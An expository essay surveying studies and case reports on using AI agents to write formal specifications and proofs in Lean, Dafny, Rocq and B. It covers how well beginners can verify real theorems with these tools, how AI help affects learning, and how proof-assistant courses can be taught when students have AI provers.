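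The argument is sound, but it applies just as much to a human expert writing a specification for a client. The expert also has to guess what an incomplete description means, and no proof can confirm the guess. So the argument gives no reason to think that people will write better specifications than AI. It does mean that whoever wants the program has to approve the specification, and needs a way to understand what it allows.

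### Ways to find out what the user wants

One approach is for AI to ask questions before it writes anything formal. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues tested this on all 189 VERINA tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could ask up to three or ten questions about each task, and then wrote a clearer description for a model to translate into Lean. With GPT-5.6 as the translator, the share of correct specifications rose from 59.3% to 65.6% with either limit. When Sonnet did the translation itself, the share fell from 60.3% to 57.7% with three questions and 56.1% with ten. Sonnet's losses were mainly in the conditions on the program's output, so its translation may have left out useful answers. None of these differences was statistically conclusive.

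This was also an easy test of asking questions, because another copy of Sonnet played the user and could see the reference specification and test inputs. Real users may give vague answers or, like Dodds's clients, have no answer.

Concrete examples are easier to judge. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about the results. If someone wants the elements shared by two lists, TiCoder might ask whether `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` should give `[2, 2]`. A "no" means that each shared element should be listed only once. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%, though the study was small and used benchmark problems. If all the candidate programs are based on the same misunderstanding, TiCoder can't reveal it.

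Testing a specification against wrong outputs can also be automated. For the problem of finding shared elements, GPT-4 wrote a specification that expert reviewers labelled "strong", although an empty result always satisfied it. An automatic check found this gap by altering correct outputs, but someone still has to supply those correct outputs.

Comparing independently written specifications is a good way to find slips. Codex and Kimi together flagged 77 of the 81 CLEVER problems in which Claude Code had found a faulty reference or helper definition. But specifications can agree and still be wrong. Three specifications written by Codex or Kimi repeated the reference's mistake, and Claude Code twice proved two specifications equivalent when no program could meet either. Specifications can also share a mistake if a model derives them from the same faulty program. To address this, *Are LLM-Generated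 Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) proposes having the model work out the expected conditions from the written requirement before it uses the code.

When two sound specifications disagree, a proof can show that they differ but not which one the user meant. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude Code to write up to four specifications for each problem, covering every reasonable reading. Among the 80 problems with sound reference specifications, this raised the number where it matched the reference from 61 to only 65.

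Another option is a specification language that users can read themselves. *FlowCheck* (2026) describes one for people who build web apps with AI but don't program. The language covers only what users can see and do in the app and where information goes, and the app's interface displays the rules. This gives users a much better understanding of what they're approving, but such a simple language couldn't express the correctness of a compiler or a garbage collector.

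All of these methods need a user who can recognize a wrong answer. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter post by an expert in the specification language TLA+, reports that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude". The post takes this as a sign that more people wanted to use formal methods than had the skills, but it describes the specifications that beginners write with AI as "not good".

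## Can a beginner now verify something real with these tools?

A beginner at proof assistants may still know the subject being verified. A researcher in computer arithmetic who hardly knows Lean can still recognize a wrong definition of rounding, whereas a newcomer to both may not. By 2026, beginners who knew their subject could get substantial results with a proof agent, and one student formalized the theorems of a research paper in about two working days. People who know neither Lean nor the subject can also get proofs that a kernel accepts, but they can hardly tell what those proofs establish, or whether an agent that has run all night is making progress.

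The controlled trials are small, and none had complete newcomers use a current proof agent, but they give some idea of where AI helps most.

### Formalizing with AI in 2025

*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) describes a user study from the summer of 2025. Seven participants, three of whom rated themselves beginners in Lean, had to formalize six problems and their proofs from ordinary mathematical language. Each participant did three problems with any AI tools they liked and three without AI. A formalization counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

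Over the 42 trials, access to AI raised the probability of a correct formalization by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. It had no significant effect on time. People took an estimated seven minutes or so longer with AI, but the interval ran from 44 minutes less to 57 minutes more, so the study could easily have missed a real reduction in time.

Some of the problems were much harder in Lean than on paper. One asked for the number of ways to cover a 2 × 3 board with two dominoes and two single squares. These are easy to count by hand, but stating the question in Lean is awkward. Nobody solved the geometry problem, which depends on a point that obviously exists in the drawing. Proving that it exists in Lean requires the intermediate value theorem.

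The participant who relied most on AI had limited experience of both Lean and mathematics. To solve 12*x* ≡ 9 (mod 15), this person pasted the problem into ChatGPT and Claude, then spent an hour copying the chatbots' code into Lean and the error messages back. Later the participant told GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to "finish this", and accepted seven of its eight suggestions in five minutes. The result was correct but took about three times as long as average, and it was the only one of the six problems the participant solved. Another beginner used Copilot sparingly on the domino problem, stopped to read its suggestions, rejected many, and got a correct answer. Two cases don't establish that caution made the difference, since the second beginner may have known more.

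In late 2025, Collins and colleagues also surveyed 31 people with some experience of formalization. Of the 27 who described how they would like to work, 19 wanted AI to automate central parts of formalization, but only 11 mentioned using it to discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to use AI while keeping high-level creative or strategic control, and another four never wanted to use it. Keeping this control is harder for a beginner, because it requires knowing which lemmas are worth proving and which definitions will work.

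### Why students gained more in Dafny than in B

Students have also tried AI on program verification. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) gave two Dafny problems, one about a queue and one about a search tree, to 14 master's students who had just studied Dafny in a course. Each student worked on one problem with GPT-4.1 and the other without AI, with 30 minutes for each.

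Both problems had two parts. In the first, students received the specification of a method and had to write code that met it. In the second, they received only a description in ordinary language and had to write the specification too. These are the average scores out of 20:

| | With GPT-4.1 | Without AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification supplied | 19.52 | 9.90 | 9.62 |
| Student also writes the specification | 15.26 | 8.82 | 6.44 |
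| Both parts | 17.39 | 9.36 | 8.03 |

All 14 students passed with GPT-4.1, and five passed without it. But the graders gave partial credit, so a high score didn't mean that Dafny had accepted the program. Seven students got a fully verified solution to the first part without much manual work, and only two did so for the second. One student who wrote no code unaided scored 19 with GPT-4.1 but had little confidence in the answer. Another didn't realize that the model's solution was correct and asked for changes.

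An earlier study found no benefit from AI help. In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025) had undergraduates turn English requirements into a specification in the B method, which describes software as a machine with variables, operations that change them, and invariants. The students first worked without AI and later used ChatGPT for a different exercise of similar difficulty. Average correctness fell from 77.9% to 59.8% among six students in 2023, and from 73.3% to 70.9% among ten students in 2024.

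This is weak evidence that ChatGPT made the specifications worse. The study had no control group, and the researchers asked students to reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as they could while putting correctness first. Students who relied on ChatGPT less did better, but good students may have needed it less. ChatGPT seemed to help students identify the operations the machine needed, but not write them.

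The different models must explain part of the contrast with Dafny, since the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-3.5 in 2023 and GPT-4 in 2024. The task probably also mattered. In Dafny, students could pass the verifier's error messages back to the model. In the B exercise, the instructors graded whether the specification captured the English requirements, which no tool could have checked for the students. The Dafny scores fit this explanation, because the gain was smaller where students had to write the specification.

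In a newer trial, AI helped a lot with specifications too. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) tested an editor extension that writes the specification, invariants and any hints the verifier needs. Seven master's students with six weeks of Dafny experience completed 85.7% of their tasks with the extension and 42.1% without it. The average time fell from 11.1 to 6.2 minutes.

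However, the researchers had supplied tests that only a correct specification could pass. Suppose a function should return a position at which *x* occurs in a list, or −1 if *x* is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a specification that also allowed other negative numbers, such as −5. Dafny verified the code because it met this specification. But Dafny checks such tests using only the specification, so it couldn't prove that the answer for a missing element would be −1, and the test failed. This is encouraging for beginners, because someone who can't read a specification may still know the right answers for a few inputs.

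### What has changed since the first studies

Collins and colleagues finished their user study in August 2025, before coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex became popular. The inexperienced participant spent an hour copying code and error messages back and forth. An agent now does this by itself, many times faster and usually with a better model.

Beginners have reported successes with these agents. In *When AI Learned to Prove*, Kumar (2026) describes going from no experience of Lean to 22 checked theorems with Claude Code, including a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. These were known results, so the agent didn't have to find new mathematics. But even simple known results can be hard for a learner to prove formally, as Buzzard found when he got stuck proving that reversing a list twice gives back the original list.

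Another approach hides Lean from the user altogether. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied 23 linear algebra students, none of whom could write a Lean proof. The students wrote proofs in ordinary language. LeanSide translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it, and translated the result back so that students could see how it had interpreted their writing. About 59% of their revisions improved the proof and 29% made no progress, often because the Lean error concerned a much lower-level detail than the student was thinking about.

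LeanSide sometimes corrected a mistake without alerting the student. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and write a product whose dimensions don't match. Lean can't express such a step, so the translator would add the transpose and verify the corrected version. Students often discovered the error by noticing that the translation differed from what they had written. In three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because a green mark drew their attention elsewhere. Overall, they agreed with experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. When the researchers showed them the Lean code behind a step, 20 of the 23 students found nothing more in it that they needed.

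So people can benefit from a proof assistant without learning its language, at least on prepared material. The researchers built a small library of lemmas around the expected solutions to each of the course's 14 questions, and LeanSide could reject a correct step that lay outside that library. LeanSide rejected or marked as incomplete 15 of the 56 fully correct proofs.

### Two working days for a paper on rounding

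A better test is an unchecked theorem that somebody needs. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a post from a programming languages group at the University of Washington (UW PLSE), describes such a case from spring 2026. Its author, a student, had submitted a paper about number formats and wanted to be sure of its theorems before the reviewers replied. The student had taken one class on proof assistants and hadn't enjoyed using them.

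Double rounding means rounding a number first to a finer format and then to a coarser one, which can give a different answer from rounding once. For example, 1.46 rounded to one decimal place is 1.5, which then rounds to 2, but rounding 1.46 directly to a whole number gives 1. The paper's theorems give conditions under which both methods produce the same answer. Some of them use a mode called rounding to odd, in which a number that doesn't fit the finer format is rounded to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 1.

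The student installed Lean, downloaded a precompiled copy of Mathlib, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, and asked for a plan. Within an hour Claude had translated the definitions and proved the first few of the eight theorems. It proved more after some further prompting, and the work seemed almost finished.

While checking the statements, the student noticed that Claude had added assumptions to some of them. The student asked Claude to remove them, but it kept getting stuck trying to derive them from the paper's own assumptions. When the student suggested proving a different lemma, Claude gave a counterexample. The paper had not fully defined rounding to odd, and Claude had guessed the missing cases wrong. The student discussed this with a coauthor, completed the definition, and excluded one number format.

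A second counterexample showed that rounding to odd still behaved unexpectedly in formats with only one binary digit of precision. This is probably because every nonzero number in such a format has 1 as its only significant digit, so "the odd neighbour" doesn't distinguish between the two neighbours. This time the paper did need an extra assumption, though a weaker one than Claude had inserted.

After half a working day, Claude had written nearly 2,000 lines, but two theorems still had unwanted assumptions and one had no proof. The rest took until the end of the second day, mostly with the student telling Claude to keep going. The finished project had more than 5,000 lines. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* estimates, from interviews with Mathlib contributors, that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day. At that rate 5,000 lines would take 20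 to 33 days, although a person would probably have needed fewer lines.

The student did a lot of what a specialist in rounding does and very little of what a Lean course teaches. Someone without a background in rounding could have accepted the extra assumptions. UW PLSE similarly advises users to ask themselves whether they would recognize a bug if they saw it.

### Three thousand dollars and five unproved lemmas

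The other account, Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem*, is less positive. It describes a researcher using Claude on a Rocq project about Rust, a programming language that controls which parts of a program may use each piece of data. The project had two models of how Rust programs borrow data, and the researcher wanted to prove that a relation between them still holds after each operation. Claude proved most cases easily. The hard case was a move, which takes a value out of its place in memory and marks that place as empty.

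The relation described the program's state as a template with two holes, one for each end of a loan. After a move had overwritten part of the state, the proof had to find a template that fitted the new state. Claude made four attempts:

1. It worked directly with the templates and tried different inductions for hundreds of compilations.
2. It tried to prove that a filled-in state determines its template. One step needed an argument about sizes, and at least a dozen versions of it failed.
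3. It split the problem into cases. This worked when the two holes were in different variables and failed when they were in the same one.
4. It replaced the holes with paths, such as "the first component of *x*". If two paths don't overlap, the order of writing to them makes no difference, so a move can't disturb the loan. Claude wrote about 1,000 lines on this basis but couldn't connect them to the project's original definitions.

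After four days, more than 3,000 compilations and about $3,000, five lemmas still ended in `Admitted`, a placeholder for a missing proof. A student on the project, Aleksandr Pak, then took over and finished the proof in two days. It has no placeholders left, but it relies on two axioms that the project deliberately assumes.

The researcher's conclusion that Claude can't supply mathematical insight seems too harsh. According to the account's title, the student "did it better", but Pak built on Claude's file about paths, had its notes on what hadn't worked, and simplified the connection that Claude had failed to make. The idea that solved the problem was already in Claude's fourth attempt. Claude was much worse at giving up on its second attempt. The researcher thinks a person would have dropped the lemma about templates after three failures and looked for another route.

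The researcher knew Rocq and the project well but still made the mistake of letting Claude run for four days. The resulting advice is to stop if $500 and a day of attempts have produced no progress.

### What still gets in a beginner's way

Syntax is no longer much of an obstacle. In tests by Faria and colleagues, 27% of GPT-4's attempts at Dafny contained syntax errors, compared with 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Agents also search for lemmas and write routine proofs. The rounding paper's author needed hardly any skill in syntax, lemma search or routine proofs.

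Setting up the software is still a nuisance. A user has to install a version manager, Lean and usually Mathlib, then give the agent access to them. Several of the experienced Lean users in the 2025 study complained that AI tools were hard to get working. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with lemma search, access to the proof state and an independent proof check already connected. A mathematician used it to prove an identity about partitions (the ways of writing a number as a sum) by sending 28 chat messages, most of which only approved Lea's proposals. More tools like this will probably remove most of the setup problem.

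Cost is harder to plan for. The rounding proof used over a third of the weekly allowance on an expensive subscription that somebody else paid for. Easy proofs now cost cents, but a beginner can't easily tell beforehand which proofs will be easy, and the ones that fail tend to cost the most.

A more serious problem is recognizing a wrong statement. In Kaufman and Murali's 2026 study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are conditions that a function's output should satisfy, for short functions. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and they were equally confident about both.

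One function returned the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but rebuilt the answer from the first list without removing duplicates, so for `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` it required `[1, 1]` instead of `[1]`. Plain-English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident.

The LeanSide students did much better at spotting bad translations, perhaps because they were checking their own reasoning and knew what they had meant. That would also explain why the rounding paper's author caught the added assumptions. The flaws that Sosso and colleagues found in the CLEVER benchmark show that experience with Lean alone doesn't guarantee catching such errors. AI reviewers miss errors too. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent produced a detailed mathematical text for $70 and a day of human review, while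 a person would take about five days to write one by hand. The agent also reviewed its own work, but it missed many slightly wrong definitions and assumptions that the human expert caught.

Beginners also have trouble telling when an agent is stuck. A proof attempt can fail because the agent needs more time, has chosen a bad approach, or is trying to prove a false statement, and the error messages look much the same in each case. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* reports that, on the Putnam game problem whose formal version had a loophole, Claude spent about nine hours trying to prove a stricter version before it concluded that the formalization was flawed. The researchers then pointed it to a different formalization, and it found a proof in about an hour.

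Recognizing some warning signs doesn't take much expertise. An agent that keeps trying small variations of one lemma, or adds assumptions to a theorem, may be trying to prove a false statement. A beginner can easily ask it for a counterexample and can set a spending limit. Finding a better formalization when the first one fails is much harder without knowing the subject.

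## What do learners lose when they skip proving by hand?

Beginners who supervise a proof agent often can't tell why it is stuck. People who prove theorems by hand get a lot of practice at working this out, because their own attempts keep failing. A learner whose agent proves every exercise at the first request misses that practice. Nobody has measured the effect of this in a proof assistant, but trials in programming and mathematics suggest that learners could learn less, and that the effect depends on how they use the AI.

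### What a stuck proof teaches

Here are two ways to reverse a list in Lean:

```lean
def rev {α : Type} : List α → List α
  | [] => []
  | a :: as => rev as ++ [a]

def fastRev {α : Type} : List α → List α → List α
  | [], acc => acc
  | a :: as, acc => fastRev as (a :: acc)
```

The first function, `rev`, takes the first element off the list, reverses the rest, and puts that element at the end. This is slow for long lists because Lean has to walk through a list to add something at its end. `fastRev` avoids this by moving the elements one at a time onto the front of a second list, called an accumulator. `fastRev [1, 2, 3] []` becomes `fastRev [2, 3] [1]`, then `fastRev [3] [2, 1]`, then `fastRev [] [3, 2, 1]`, which returns `[3, 2, 1]`.

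Suppose a learner wants to prove that `fastRev xs [] = rev xs` for every list `xs`. The obvious method is induction on `xs`. The table shows the simplified proof state for the longer list, `a :: as`, in three attempts.

| Statement | Assumption about `as` | Remaining goal |
|---|---|---|
| `fastRev xs [] = rev xs` | `fastRev as [] = rev as` | `fastRev as [a] = rev as ++ [a]` |
| `fastRev xs acc = rev xs ++ acc`, for one fixed `acc` | `fastRev as acc = rev as ++ acc` | `fastRev as (a :: acc) = rev as ++ a :: acc` |
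| The same equation, for every `acc` | `∀ acc, fastRev as acc = rev as ++ acc` | `fastRev as (a :: acc) = rev as ++ a :: acc` |

The first attempt gets stuck because the assumption covers only an empty accumulator, but the accumulator in the goal is `[a]`. The statement is too specific, though a beginner may respond by trying one tactic after another.

The learner therefore has to replace `[]` with a variable. But `fastRev xs acc = rev xs` is false, because `fastRev [1] [2]` is `[1, 2]`, while `rev [1]` is `[1]`. To find the right equation, the learner has to work out that `fastRev` puts the reversed list in front of any accumulator it is given. The equation is then `fastRev xs acc = rev xs ++ acc`, and setting `acc` to `[]` gives back the original claim.

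This attempt also gets stuck, because the assumption covers one fixed `acc` and the goal needs it for `a :: acc`. Proving the equation for all accumulators at once solves the problem, and in Lean that takes two extra words, `generalizing acc`:

```lean
theorem fastRev_eq {α : Type} (xs acc : List α) :
    fastRev xs acc = rev xs ++ acc := by
  induction xs generalizing acc with
  | nil => simp [fastRev, rev]
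  | cons a as ih => simp [fastRev, rev, ih]
```

Teachers have used this example for years. *Theory Itrev*, a tutorial file for Isabelle, draws two rules of thumb from the same failures: replace constants with variables, and prove the claim for all values of any variable that changes in the recursive calls. It warns that harder proofs may need a generalization that no rule of thumb will supply. A Rocq lecture file from the University of Washington keeps both failed attempts, with the comments "STUCK!" and "STUCK AGAIN!", and has students compare the assumptions.

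Of the seven tasks, this exercise mainly trains planning proofs. The general equation is an invariant. At every stage of the calculation, reversing the remaining list and appending the accumulator gives the same result. For example, `rev [2, 3] ++ [1]` and `rev [3] ++ [2, 1]` both equal `[3, 2, 1]`. Finding properties like this took up much of the effort on seL4. The exercise also gives a little practice in auditing, since the learner has to notice that a plausible equation is false. It trains tactic writing too, but the finished proof has only three short lines of tactics.

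### The nearest evidence on proofs

No controlled study seems to have measured how well people can write proofs in a proof assistant without AI after learning with it. The Dafny trials scored students while they still had access to the AI.

The closest trial concerns proofs on paper. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 students in a proof course at Carnegie Mellon University. About half of them, chosen at random, got early access to a chatbot and to a tool that comments on a student's own draft. While only these students had access, their homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the others'. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, they scored an estimated 2.47 points lower (95% confidence interval: 5.60 lower to 0.66 higher). Better homework didn't lead to a better exam, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether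 early access did any harm.

Later, when everyone had access, heavier chatbot users did worse on the following exam, by about 3 points per 100 messages. Students chose how much to use it, and the less confident ones used it more. Chen and colleagues adjusted for confidence and earlier grades, but struggling students may still have differed in unmeasured ways. Heavier use of the tool that required a draft first was not linked to lower scores.

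### Programming and school mathematics

In the trial most similar to learning a proof assistant, developers learned a new programming library. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

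The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had more mistakes to fix. The median developer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works.

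Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
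| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to check the code and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people who kept trying to understand the code did about as well as the group without AI. The groups were tiny and self-selected, so the more interested developers may have asked better questions. Still, the worst scores came from people who passed their errors to the AI, as beginners often do with Lean.

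*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, reports a much larger trial in a Turkish high school, where nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics they had already covered in class. The control group had only their notes and textbook, some students also had a basic GPT-4 chatbot, and others had a version that gave hints, designed with teachers, instead of answers. According to Fan's summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students with the basic chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower on the exam that followed without AI. Those with the hint version scored 127% higher in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than the control group's.

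AI can also affect how long people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and removed the AI without warning before the last three problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. Solving at least three was much easier with AI, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group.

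In a second experiment with 585 people, Liu and colleagues selected participants with a test before the AI was available. The gap was smaller this time, with AI users solving 71% of the problems and people who had worked alone solving 77%. The difference in skipped problems was no longer significant. Most of the loss was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. AI users who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost as many as the people who had worked alone.

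These experiments lasted minutes, so they can't establish that people lose a skill permanently. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test people after they have verified things with AI, makes the same point. There is a little evidence over longer periods. Fan cites an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses almost three years of data from a commercial learning platform and links generative AI to spending less time on mathematics problems and learning less from them. It has millions of observations but no random assignment.

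### When AI helps people learn

Using AI does not always make students learn less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their new essays, written without AI, were clearer and more relevant.

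Students with access to AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Having the AI write some of the essay left them more time to learn the material, which probably helped because the test was about the topic. Here too, the lasting gains were mostly among students who had asked for explanations. Students who had the AI write text for them produced slightly better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

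*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 adults worked on logic puzzles, using five clues to determine the order of six objects. In the middle part of the session, some people could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. Afterwards, without help, all groups were equally accurate. But people who had been offered help for a smaller deduction took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those offered it for a larger deduction and 92 for those who had never had help.

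People who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, and once Wu and colleagues accounted for this, the number of requests made no clear difference. This fits the other trials, but the comparison wasn't randomized. Overall improvement was also smaller with cheap help than with no help, but the difference was significant only by a lenient statistical test.

The obvious explanation for the mixed results is that they depend on whether the learner or the chatbot does the thinking. Fan considers this a strong candidate but points out that no experiment has randomized who does the thinking. Researchers can assign people a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives hints, but each person decides how hard to think about the reply.

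### Would the same happen with a proof assistant?

One clear advantage of a proof assistant over most of these settings is that it checks every step. The chatbot in the Carnegie Mellon trial sometimes misled students. One student was counting five-card hands with exactly two jacks and chose three different ranks for the other cards. This leaves out hands such as two jacks, two kings and a five, so it gives 84,480 hands instead of 103,776. The chatbot suggested that the method might count too many hands, but Lean would reject any proof of that claim.

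But exact feedback didn't prevent the losses in the other experiments. Liu and colleagues showed people the correct solution after every wrong answer. The puzzle solvers saw how many objects they had placed correctly, then the solution. Trio users could run their code as often as they liked. Feedback teaches people something only if they use it. A proof assistant's exact feedback makes it good for teaching, but also makes its exercises very easy to delegate to a proof agent, which reads the error messages and proof states in the learner's place.

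I expect the debugging result to carry over best, since Lean learners also have to interpret errors in an unfamiliar formal language. The result for school mathematics is a weaker guide, because those students were reviewing material they had already met and had no program to check their reasoning. Contractor and Reyes's result may carry over to people who want to understand what a theorem states and why it matters, since they have more time to read definitions if an agent writes the tactics. Their result is weaker evidence about learning to find a proof, because none of the students had to construct one.

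It is also unclear how much people learn by proving things by hand in a proof assistant. *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (Otte, Bos and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 first-year students at Utrecht University. Waterproof is built on Rocq and lets students write proofs in a restricted form of English. On a paper quiz, the 16 students who had done at least five Waterproof exercises set out their reasoning more explicitly, announcing separate cases 4.31 times on average, compared with 2.78 in classes that didn't use Waterproof. After adjustment for earlier grades, students who did more exercises had slightly higher quiz marks, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

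Students chose whether to use Waterproof, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to try it. The active users also rated the feedback they received in the course lower than other students did, and Otte and colleagues suspect that these users didn't see Waterproof's error messages as feedback. A beginner stuck on the reversal proof could easily see Lean's output the same way, because Lean displays the goal it can't close but doesn't suggest proving something more general.

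### Is proving by hand becoming obsolete?

There is a good case for learners spending little time on tactics. Agents wrote nearly all the new proofs in the recent software projects, and in September 2025 Galois's Mike Dodds described himself as Claude's "project manager". He wrote that even experts find this kind of proof slow and error-prone. If people will rarely write tactics at work, learners might be better off practising specifications instead.

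Ordinary automation was also removing some of this work. *Functional Programming in Lean* teaches the accumulator lesson with a function that adds up a list, then introduces functional induction, which follows the function's recursive calls. For `fastRev`, this would supply the assumption with `a :: acc` already in place, preventing the second failed attempt. The `grind` tactic can then do the algebra. The learner still has to find the general equation, but no longer has to track which variables are fixed.

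The blogger Rado, who is working through Terence Tao's Lean companion to his analysis textbook, learned the basic tactics by completing several chapters by hand. Rado then wondered what there was to learn if AI wrote the Lean, but wouldn't necessarily recommend doing those chapters by hand to a newcomer, because it didn't seem efficient.

Paraskevopoulou partly agrees. She expects researchers to spend less time on the mechanics of tactics and more on designing proof strategies. But she argues that evaluating, guiding and debugging AI-written proofs takes expertise that is hard to acquire without hands-on proving.

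Claude's first version of the main theorem for Paraskevopoulou's compiler is a good example of what she means. It made no allowance for later code. Suppose a program calculates a value and then uses it in a second step. To prove the whole program correct by induction, she needed to apply the theorem to the first step, whose translation is followed by the translation of the second. This works only if the theorem holds whatever code comes next, just as the reversal proof works only if the equation holds for every accumulator. Paraskevopoulou recognized that Claude had made the beginner's mistake of stating the theorem too narrowly, though on a much harder problem.

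Her experience with the earlier proof clearly helped. But one case can't show that proving by hand is the only way to get that experience. Somebody who had studied many finished proofs might have noticed the same gap. Newer models may also make this mistake less often. Experience also isn't always enough, as the researcher with the $3,000 Rocq proof found.

However, the LeanSide students caught wrong statements with little or no knowledge of Lean, by comparing them with something they already understood, and the rounding paper describes another such case. Paraskevopoulou had to see that a statement was too weak for the proof to work. Knowing the subject may well be enough to catch a wrong statement, but recognizing one that is too weak probably does take experience of failed proofs.

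### What would settle the argument

A trial could test this directly by randomly assigning newcomers to learn Lean by hand, with an AI that gives only hints, or with an agent that writes complete proofs. A fourth group could use the agent and spend the time it saves on reading definitions and looking for flaws in specifications. All four groups should study for the same number of hours, since otherwise the people who proved by hand might do better only because they had practised longer.

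Several weeks later, everyone would do three kinds of task:

- **Proving without AI.** At least one theorem should need a more general statement, as list reversal does.
- **Auditing.** Some theorems would have an extra assumption or a conclusion that is too weak, and people would have to find the flaw.
- **Supervising an agent.** The agent would be stuck, in some cases because the lemma is false and in others because the statement is too specific, and people would have to decide what it should do next.

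People who learned to prove by hand would almost certainly do best at proving without AI, so that result alone wouldn't show much about whether manual proving is obsolete. If Paraskevopoulou is right, they should also be better at supervising the agent and perhaps at auditing. If manual proving is obsolete, the group that practised reading specifications should do at least as well at both supervising and auditing.

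Such a trial would need more people than most studies of proof assistants have had. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups takes about 64 people in each, or roughly 250 for all four groups, so several universities would have to run it together. The result for supervising agents might be out of date within a year or two if agents learn to recognize false lemmas and find their own generalizations. The auditing result should last longer, because somebody will still have to judge whether a theorem matches what they intended.

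## How can a proof assistant course be taught when students have AI provers?

Teachers have to set exercises and assign grades long before anyone runs such a trial. Proof assistants used to make grading easy. In take-home labs at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, each theorem is worth a fixed number of points. A program adds up the points for the theorems a student has proved, and students can resubmit as often as they like. Writing a proof that Rocq's kernel would accept took hours of work and some understanding, so a full score was good evidence that a student could prove theorems, unless they had copied.

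When students have proof agents, a full score still shows that the proofs are correct, but no longer that the student could have written any of them. An agent can write a different proof for every student, so comparing submissions won't reveal much. There is also no reliable way to detect AI use, as Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas point out in *Gen AI in Proof-Based Math Courses* (2025).

### Teaching Lean or teaching with Lean

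How much AI provers affect a course depends on what the course is for. *Teaching mathematics using Lean* (Massot, 2025) distinguishes courses that teach Lean from courses that use Lean to teach something else, such as mathematical reasoning. In a course on Lean itself, writing formal proofs is the skill students are meant to learn, and an agent can do most of the exercises. In a course on reasoning, the goal is for students to write better proofs on paper. The teacher can test that with an ordinary written exam, so AI mainly threatens the practice beforehand. In the Carnegie Mellon trial, early access to AI raised homework scores but not exam scores, which suggests that this threat is real.

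Even without AI, practice in Lean doesn't automatically improve proofs on paper. Massot taught a course at Orsay, near Paris, to 60 good first-year students, with twelve two-hour computer labs. For two years, the course used ordinary Lean. The students liked it, but Massot found the effect on their written proofs disappointing. He then built Verbose Lean, in which students write proofs in a restricted form of ordinary mathematical language. He stresses that its purpose is to improve proofs on paper, not to make Lean easier to type.

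This is a reason to be careful with AI translators in such a course. Massot wants students to distinguish between stating that a number *δ* exists and taking a particular *δ* to use in the next step. Beginners often confuse the two. Verbose Lean can require the right wording, but a language model that accepts any wording could correct the mistake without alerting the student, as LeanSide sometimes did.

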